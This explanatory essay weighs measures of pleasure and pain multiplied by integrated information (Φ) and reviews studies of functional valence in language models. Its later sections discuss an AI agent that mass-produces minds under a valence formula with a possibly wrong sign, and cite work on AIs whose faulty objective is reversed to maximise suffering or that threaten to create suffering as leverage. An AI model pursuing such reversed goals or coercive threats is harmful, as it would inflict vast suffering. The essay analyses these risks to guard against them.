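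A dark, silent room raises a similar question, because it is about as uniform as an environment can be, yet most people would soon want to leave. Qualia Computing's *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence* (2021) reports that the blogger Scott Alexander asked how literally QRI took the theory and whether his counter-examples went against it. One reply is that a uniform room need not produce a uniform experience. Gómez-Emilsson also describes boredom as a mechanism that adds dissonance when the brain stops learning, which is why nobody can stay happy for ever by looking at a cathedral. Researchers could test that explanation if they can detect the added dissonance. Otherwise, defenders of the theory could use it to explain away any symmetrical sight or sound that people don't enjoy.

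Pleasure in unpleasant things is also hard to explain. A reader called Sam, commenting in 2018 on the extract from Johnson's book, argued that rage, fear and even nausea can be euphoric when people stop suppressing them, and that a sensation feels bad because people believe it is bad. He suggested that symmetry often triggers pleasure without being pleasure. Gómez-Emilsson discusses a similar case, the enjoyment of hot sauce. He says the burning is unpleasant but raises the energy of the whole experience, which allows pleasant resonances to form. This is possible, but to show it he would need to detect the resonances independently of the enjoyment.

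The most serious objection to using the theory to guide decisions about suffering is that symmetry has no necessary connection with wanting or avoiding anything. A robot might seek rewards, protect an injured limb and take painkillers when it is damaged. An engineer could apparently program it to seek either more or less symmetrical states. Reversing the sign of its rewards would change what it pursues without reliably changing its symmetry. The theory might therefore assign great bliss to a system that wants nothing, much as Aaronson argued that IIT assigns a high degree of consciousness to a system that does nothing intelligent.

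Johnson replies that evolved brains rely on symmetry to correct errors and stay stable, so symmetry should be closely linked to what animals seek. He thinks it would take extraordinary effort to evolve or build an agent that sought out its own suffering. He also thinks a robot running on an ordinary computer would have only slight and fragmentary experiences anyway. Finally, he doubts that common sense is a reliable guide to consciousness in unfamiliar systems.

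Johnson accepts that behaviour and valence have no direct causal link. In his book he says that people's reports of their feelings depend on the brain's computations, while the feelings themselves depend on its underlying physical state. Evolution has kept reports and feelings matched, but an artificial intervention could change how someone feels without changing what they say. Magnetic stimulation of the thalamus is such an intervention, yet Johnson's test of it relies on people's reports of how it feels.

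## Multiplying Φ by a measure of pleasure and pain

Suppose researchers found a reliable measure of valence, whether in symmetry or somewhere else. An agent could then multiply the Φ of each experience by its valence, v, and add up the results:

value = Σ (Φ × v)

This signed objective sums the neutral theorist's earlier formula over all experiences. Johnson's formula for hedonic status is a similar product that includes intensity as a third factor. A patient in agony on the operating table scores below zero and an anaesthetised patient scores about zero, so the agent would allow the anaesthetic.

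*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), a paper on AI welfare, also proposes rating AI systems separately on consciousness and on valence, because a single measure of consciousness would miss cases where these features diverge. For example, a system might monitor itself well but be unable to suffer.

### What v has to supply

v must have a magnitude as well as a plus or minus sign, because otherwise a stubbed toe would count as being as bad as torture whenever the two had the same Φ. It must also meet the earlier requirements for a valence function, including a true zero, a scale that works across minds and a way to handle mixed experiences.

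A mistake about the zero point brings back the original problem. If every v is too high by an amount c, the total becomes

Σ Φ × (v + c) = Σ (Φ × v) + c × Σ Φ

The last term is c times total Φ, so the agent is partly a Φ-maximiser again. Suppose a grid has a Φ of a million and its experience is neutral. If c is only 0.1, the grid scores 100,000, about as much as 50 pleasant mornings at 2,000 each.

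One way to look for the zero point is to ask people which experiences they would prefer to being unconscious. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey in which most of the seriously ill hospital patients considered some conditions, such as relying on a feeding tube, worse than death. But the patients were judging whole lives, often ones they had not lived, rather than single experiences. The method would also put the zero in the wrong place if consciousness is good in itself, because people should then be indifferent between unconsciousness and a slightly unpleasant experience.

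Using different units of v for different minds can also reverse the ranking, although multiplying everyone's v by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. Suppose a researcher gives −10 to the worst pain of every species. If a hen's worst pain is −2 on the human scale, a hen in that pain with a Φ of 100 would score −1,000 instead of −200, and the agent would help it before a person whose pain scores −800. If the hen's worst pain is worse than a person's, the agent could wrongly help the person first.

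Someone who enjoys a concert while their feet hurt has a mixed experience. Qualia Computing's *just look at the thing how the science of consciousness informs ethics* (2022) uses the "valence triangle" from Johnson's book to describe such experiences by how positive, negative and neutral they are. If the pleasure of the concert counts as +6 and the pain as −4, their signed sum gives a net valence of +2, the same as for a mild pleasure with no pain. Someone who thinks that pain matters more than pleasure would not treat the two experiences as equal.

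It is also unclear whether to multiply valence by the Φ of the whole experience or only by the part the pain contributes. Suppose a person looking at mountains has a headache with a valence of −3. The headache contributes 10 to their total Φ of 400, most of which comes from the view. Multiplying by the total gives −1,200. If they close their eyes and their Φ falls to 200, the score improves to −600, even though their head hurts as much as before. Multiplying by the headache's contribution of 10 avoids this, but many of the relations in the structure connect the pain to the rest of the experience, and IIT has no rule for dividing their strength between the two.

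### Whether intensity counts twice

A severe pain has a lower v than a mild one. If it also has a higher Φ because it is more intense, the product counts its intensity twice.

Suppose a pain has a valence of −4 in an experience with a Φ of 400, so it scores −1,600. The pain then becomes twice as bad, and v falls to −8. The result depends on what happens to Φ:

| Φ after the pain doubles | Score | Compared with before |
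|---|---|---|
| 400 | −3,200 | 2 times as bad |
| 410 | −3,280 | 2.05 times as bad |
| 800 | −6,400 | 4 times as bad |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) explains that IIT calculates the level of consciousness. That level need not double when a toothache becomes twice as painful. If the experience of space accounts for most of a person's Φ, as the work on grids suggests, double counting would make little difference to ordinary human pain. It would matter more for a simple creature that feels hardly anything except pain.

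Restricting v to −1, 0 or +1, so that it no longer measures strength, would prevent double counting. But then Φ alone would have to represent how bad a pain is. A pinprick and an agony with nearly the same Φ would get nearly the same score, which is worse than counting intensity twice.

A more basic doubt is whether the amount of consciousness should multiply valence at all. The patient half awake with a migraine might have a Φ of 100 and a valence of −8, for a score of −800. The traveller looking out over the market might have a Φ of 1,000 and be slightly annoyed by the noise, with a valence of −1 and a score of −1,000. An agent maximising this score that could help only one of them would quieten the market rather than treat the migraine. It seems plausible that a person's pain matters more than a worm's because the person is more conscious, but much less plausible that a migraine matters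 less because it has crowded out the rest of the patient's experience.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* lists several of these points as open questions: whether the felt intensity of pleasure and pain is a single dimension, whether attending to a pain changes its value apart from making it more intense, and what role, if any, the complexity and richness of experience play. Multiplying a signed sum of pleasure and pain by Φ assumes an answer to the last question.

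### Reading valence from what a state does

IIT's proponents have no formula for v, but functionalists, who think that a mental state is defined by what it does, have many proposals. Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, collects 13 of them from research on animals, medical disorders, philosophy and AI. He also identifies four components of valence that recur in this research:

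- Motivational role: valence moves its owner to act.
- Commensurability: it lets its owner weigh one experience against another. Some animals accept one unpleasant state to avoid a worse one.
- Self-reflexivity: a pain makes its owner want to end the pain itself, as well as whatever is causing it. Injured fish prefer places where a local anaesthetic is available.
- Mineness: the experience feels like one's own.

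Motivation could show whether v is positive or negative, trade-offs could give it a scale within one mind, and mineness would show whose Φ to multiply. But how a fish trades one pain against another doesn't show how its pain compares with a person's.

One proposal on Campero's list gives a signed number directly by equating valence, v, with the rate at which the brain's prediction errors shrink. If the errors fall from 10 to 8 in a second, v is +2, and if they rise from 8 to 10, v is −2. This gives v a natural zero when errors are steady, but that zero is in the wrong place, because a patient whose severe pain has stayed the same for an hour could have steady errors.

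Another proposal treats pain as a command. Campero describes a model by Martínez and Klein in which a sensor in a fingernail sends one of four messages, and the brain protects the nail with very high, high, low or no priority. The nail may be healthy or inflamed, and the pressure on it severe, mild or absent. Severe pressure on a healthy nail and mild pressure on an inflamed one both produce the high-priority message. If all six combinations are equally likely, the message carries about 1.92 bits about the action but only 0.92 bits about the pressure, so it is more like a command than a report. The priority could measure how bad the pain is, but only in a system that has something to protect and a way to protect it.

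### Feeling as the registration of need

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, defend an affect-first theory of consciousness that traces feeling to the regulation of bodily needs. An animal trapped in a burning building can't rely on automatic breathing. If rising carbon dioxide feels bad and falling carbon dioxide feels good, the animal can tell whether its attempts to escape are working before it is too late. On this theory, the sign of v would depend on whether the animal infers that it is getting closer to the state its body needs.

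They also argue that swapping one person's pleasure with another's pain would change how both people behave, whereas swapping their experiences of red and green might not. If so, behaviour is better evidence of the valence of an experience than of its colour.

Their research group is building an artificial agent that has to meet three competing needs in a simulated world. It receives only limited signals from its simulated body and surroundings, so it has to infer what it needs most and how confident to be in each plan. They discuss testing it for "hedonic place preference". Experts on animal and artificial consciousness chose this as the most compelling single test in an informal 2024 poll. Zebrafish, for example, learn to prefer places where they have received drugs that feel good but meet no nutritional need.

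Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would keep returning to a place where it receives signals that once meant a need was being met but no longer do. They report no results from such a test. They would not treat a pass as decisive, because an agent without feelings could pass if it had a faulty sensor. They think the mechanism behind the behaviour matters more.

If Solms and colleagues are right, an observer could easily get the sign of v wrong. In the misleading place, the agent's need is growing but the agent infers that it is shrinking. They think the agent would feel good there, but someone who looked only at the simulated body would make v negative.

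They also doubt that different needs add up. If an animal's overheating and suffocation are each at 8 out of 10, its total need is not simply 16 out of 20, because it could lower that total by cooling down and still suffocate. They accept that an agent needs a single number to choose between plans, provided it keeps the needs separate while calculating that number. But a number that is good for choosing a plan may not measure how bad the animal feels.

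### Searching for valence in language models

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews the evidence for functional valence in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude. Functional valence means states that do what pleasant and unpleasant states do, whether or not anyone feels them. The review focuses on three studies.

Sofroniew and colleagues, at Anthropic, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read stories about characters feeling 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of its internal activity for each emotion. The main dimension along which these patterns varied correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how positive the emotions are. As the dose of painkiller a user reported taking increased, the activity shifted along this dimension. But the same patterns appeared whether the emotion belonged to the model's own character, the user or a fictional person. Williams thinks the patterns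 may be closer to beliefs about emotions than to emotions.

Ren and colleagues gave models pairs of conversations, presented as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. Across 56 models tested on text, images or sound, the answers were fairly consistent, especially in larger models. The researchers could place the conversations on a single scale and estimate its zero point. In 12 models, a simple readout of internal activity predicted the choices with 82.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.6 per cent for the scale fitted to the choices. When models could end a conversation, they were more likely to end low-scoring ones, although this effect was much stronger in some models. Williams points out that a model might do this because it has learnt which topics are inappropriate.

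Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a maze of emojis, one of which earned a reward and another a penalty. The model's internal patterns for reward and penalty were nearly opposite. Strengthening the penalty pattern made the model less confident in its answers, more likely to refuse requests and prone to loops of self-doubt. The pattern may track how well the model is doing at its task. Williams compares this to a cool-headed chess player who knows a game is going badly without feeling much displeasure.

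All three studies found internal states that are positive or negative and vary in strength, which is part of what v requires, but Williams concludes that they do not establish functional valence. None of them tested whether a model acts to change its own internal state, as a person does by taking a painkiller. He suggests giving a model buttons that strengthen or weaken the suspected state and seeing which it presses again. In another study, Gilg and colleagues found that strengthening an internal preference signal could change which task a model chose, but the effect did not appear in a larger model.

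### When structure and function disagree

According to IIT, an experience is a structure, not a function, so none of these measures necessarily shows how anything feels. Campero assumes functionalism for his list and cites IIT 4.0 among the theories that depart from computational functionalism.

Suppose a person in pain and a computer simulation of that person both beg for morphine. A measure based on behaviour gives both the same v, perhaps −9. But IIT's proponents think a conventional computer has almost no consciousness, so the product is far below zero for the person and close to zero for the computer. It would also be close to zero for language models and for the artificial agent that Solms and colleagues are building, if they run on conventional hardware. If IIT is wrong about computers, the signed sum could leave out an enormous amount of suffering.

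Taking v from function and Φ from structure could give two highly conscious systems the same v when one feels worse than the other, so at least one v would be wrong. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) explains that in IIT, structure determines the quality of an experience as well as its quantity. Systems that behave alike could therefore feel different if their structures differ. The two networks that turned an eye towards a dot performed equally well, but only one had the structure of experienced space. Nobody has built a similar pair that differs in valence, and such a pair may not be possible.

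Multiplying Φ by valence is least useful for a large grid, which may stay in one state for ever. The grid has no needs and makes no choices, so a functionalist could conclude that its valence is zero, in which case the agent would have no reason to build it. But if IIT is correct, the grid's lack of behaviour doesn't show that its experience is neutral. Mayeux's circle of 40 units has a Φ above 10⁴⁶, so a valence of only −0.001 would give it a score below −10⁴³. That could outweigh every human pleasure unless human Φ is also enormous. The total might therefore depend mainly on the systems whose valence is hardest to determine.

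### A one in ten chance of the wrong sign

Suppose the agent adopts a formula for v and uses it to design an experience to mass-produce. It plans to create 10 billion minds, each with a Φ of 1 and a valence of +5, for a total of +50 billion. But there is a probability of 0.1 that the formula has the sign of this experience the wrong way round, in which case every mind has a valence of −5. The expected value is

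0.9 × 50 billion + 0.1 × (−50 billion) = 40 billion

That is 80 per cent of the intended value. An agent that maximises expected value would choose this plan over a guaranteed happy population worth 39 billion, despite a one in ten chance that all 10 billion minds will suffer. If p is the probability of the wrong sign and V is the intended value, the expected value is (1 − 2p) × V. As long as p is below one half, the agent would choose to create as many of these minds as it can.

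If the agent made 10 billion different minds and the errors were independent, about 9 billion would be happy and 1 billion would suffer. The expected value would be the same, but it would be practically impossible for all of them to suffer. Identical minds all have the same valence, so a single mistake affects them all.

Even if the formula mislabels only one design in ten, the design the agent chooses may be more likely than that to be mislabelled. Suppose 50 possible designs produce agony and 5 produce bliss. On average, the formula will label 5 of the agony designs and 4.5 of the bliss designs as "bliss". An agent that picks at random from these is therefore slightly more likely to create agony than bliss. If Gómez-Emilsson is right that the best and worst experiences have similar structures, such mistakes would be easier to make.

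A fault could also reverse the objective. Sotala and Gloor warn that a small change could turn an AI that maximises human values into one that maximises their opposite. A Φ-maximiser with this fault would minimise Φ and try to make everyone unconscious, which would be a catastrophe but would end suffering. An agent with a reversed signed objective would use v to look for the greatest suffering it could produce. Sotala and Gloor discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to avoid this danger by never giving an AI a complete representation of human values, so that reversing its goal would not identify any outcome worse than death. The repair conflicts with this proposal, because an agent can't subtract suffering from a total without representing it.

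### Giving suffering more weight or creating fewer minds

Sotala and Gloor use "suffering risk" to mean the possibility of an outcome with vastly more severe suffering than there has ever been on Earth. A large enough population with the wrong sign could be such an outcome. Sotala and Gloor use Nick Bostrom's term "flawed realization" for a future in which an AI's goals are mostly right but contain a flaw that drastically changes the result. They think such a future could contain much more suffering than one shaped by an AI with completely different goals.

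Carl Shulman argues that even a weak bias towards benevolence could lead civilisations to produce more intense pleasure than intense suffering. But his argument assumes that those who try to produce pleasure succeed, and an agent with the wrong sign for v would fail.

Sotala and Gloor describe several views about how to weigh suffering against happiness. Classical utilitarians treat them symmetrically, so 10²⁰ miserable lives are as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good. Prioritarians think helping someone matters more the worse off they are. Others believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. The table applies different weights to the plan for 10 billion minds and to a version with 1 per cent as many. It also includes maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Scores are in billions.

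| Rule | 10 billion minds | 100 million minds | No new minds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering counts the same as happiness | +40 | +0.4 | 0 | 10 billion |
| Suffering counts 3 times as much | +30 | +0.3 | 0 | 10 billion |
| Suffering counts 10 times as much | −5 | −0.05 | 0 | None |
| Maximin | −50 | −0.5 | 0 | None |

If the probability of a sign error is 0.1, the choice changes when suffering counts nine times as much as happiness. If the probability is 0.01, suffering has to count 99 times as much. A heavier weight therefore protects against a sign error only if the agent can estimate its probability fairly accurately.

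Maximin doesn't depend on the probability, but it would rule out creating a happy mind if there were even a one in a trillion chance that it would suffer. Bostrom rejects maximin because he thinks it tells us to act as if extinction were certain, and so to enjoy ourselves now without planning for the future. Sotala and Gloor reply that vast suffering would be worse than extinction, so if it is possible, maximin implies trying to prevent it.

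None of the four rules chooses the smaller population, because the scores grow in proportion to the number of minds. A strict limit on possible suffering would be one reason to start with fewer minds. If the agent must not risk more than 1 billion units of suffering, it can create at most 200 million of these minds.

A better reason to start small is to learn whether v has the right sign. Suppose an independent test is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the minds are happy or suffering. The chance that the sign is wrong and the test misses it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that the sign is right and the test confirms it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After a favourable result, the probability that the sign is wrong falls from 10 per cent to 0.01 / 0.82, or about 1.2 per cent. The full plan would then score about +43 billion even if suffering counted ten times as much as happiness. But the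 trial might cause suffering, so it should involve as few minds as possible.

The test has to be independent of the formula for v, since repeating the calculation would repeat any mistake in it. Researchers could ask people how they feel and observe which experiences animals seek out or avoid. A grid provides neither kind of evidence, so starting with a small one would limit the possible harm but wouldn't show whether a larger one would suffer.

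Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simpler, less ambitious fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety criteria. An agent with a signed objective could fall back on creating no new kinds of mind until it had independent evidence of their valence. Sotala and Gloor warn against a fallback goal of reducing suffering, because rival AIs could then threaten to create suffering to control the agent. An agent that merely refrained from creating new kinds of mind would be harder to threaten in this way, but it would do nothing for anyone already suffering.
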